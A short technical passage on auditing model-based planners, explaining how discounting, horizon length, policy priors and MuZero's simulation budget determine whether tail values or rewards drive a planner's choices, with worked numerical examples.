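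How short the horizon must be for tail values to determine the choice depends on the discount and on the plans being compared. With γ at 0.99, a difference of 1 between two tail values outweighs a reward difference of up to 0.95 when the horizon is five steps, but only up to 0.05 when it is 300. An auditor can measure the influence of tail values directly by taking the planner's best two plans at each decision and splitting the gap between their scores into a reward part and a tail part. For the commuter at the exit, turning off loses four minutes in reward and gains nine in tail value, so the tail value determines the choice.

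An auditor has to consider the strength of the prior and the breadth of the search together. Suppose MuZero is choosing between two actions, and the one with the higher prior has an average score 0.5 above the other's starting score. Under MuZero's selection formula, the other action gets its first visit after about 100 simulations if its prior is 5%, and after about 44,000 if its prior is 0.1%. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games, so its search would not try the action with the 0.1% prior, however highly the value function would rate the outcome.

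A wider search gives the value function more influence and reaches more states that the value function may overrate. Audit findings at one search budget may therefore not hold at a larger one, so the auditor should collect new end states whenever the budget changes.
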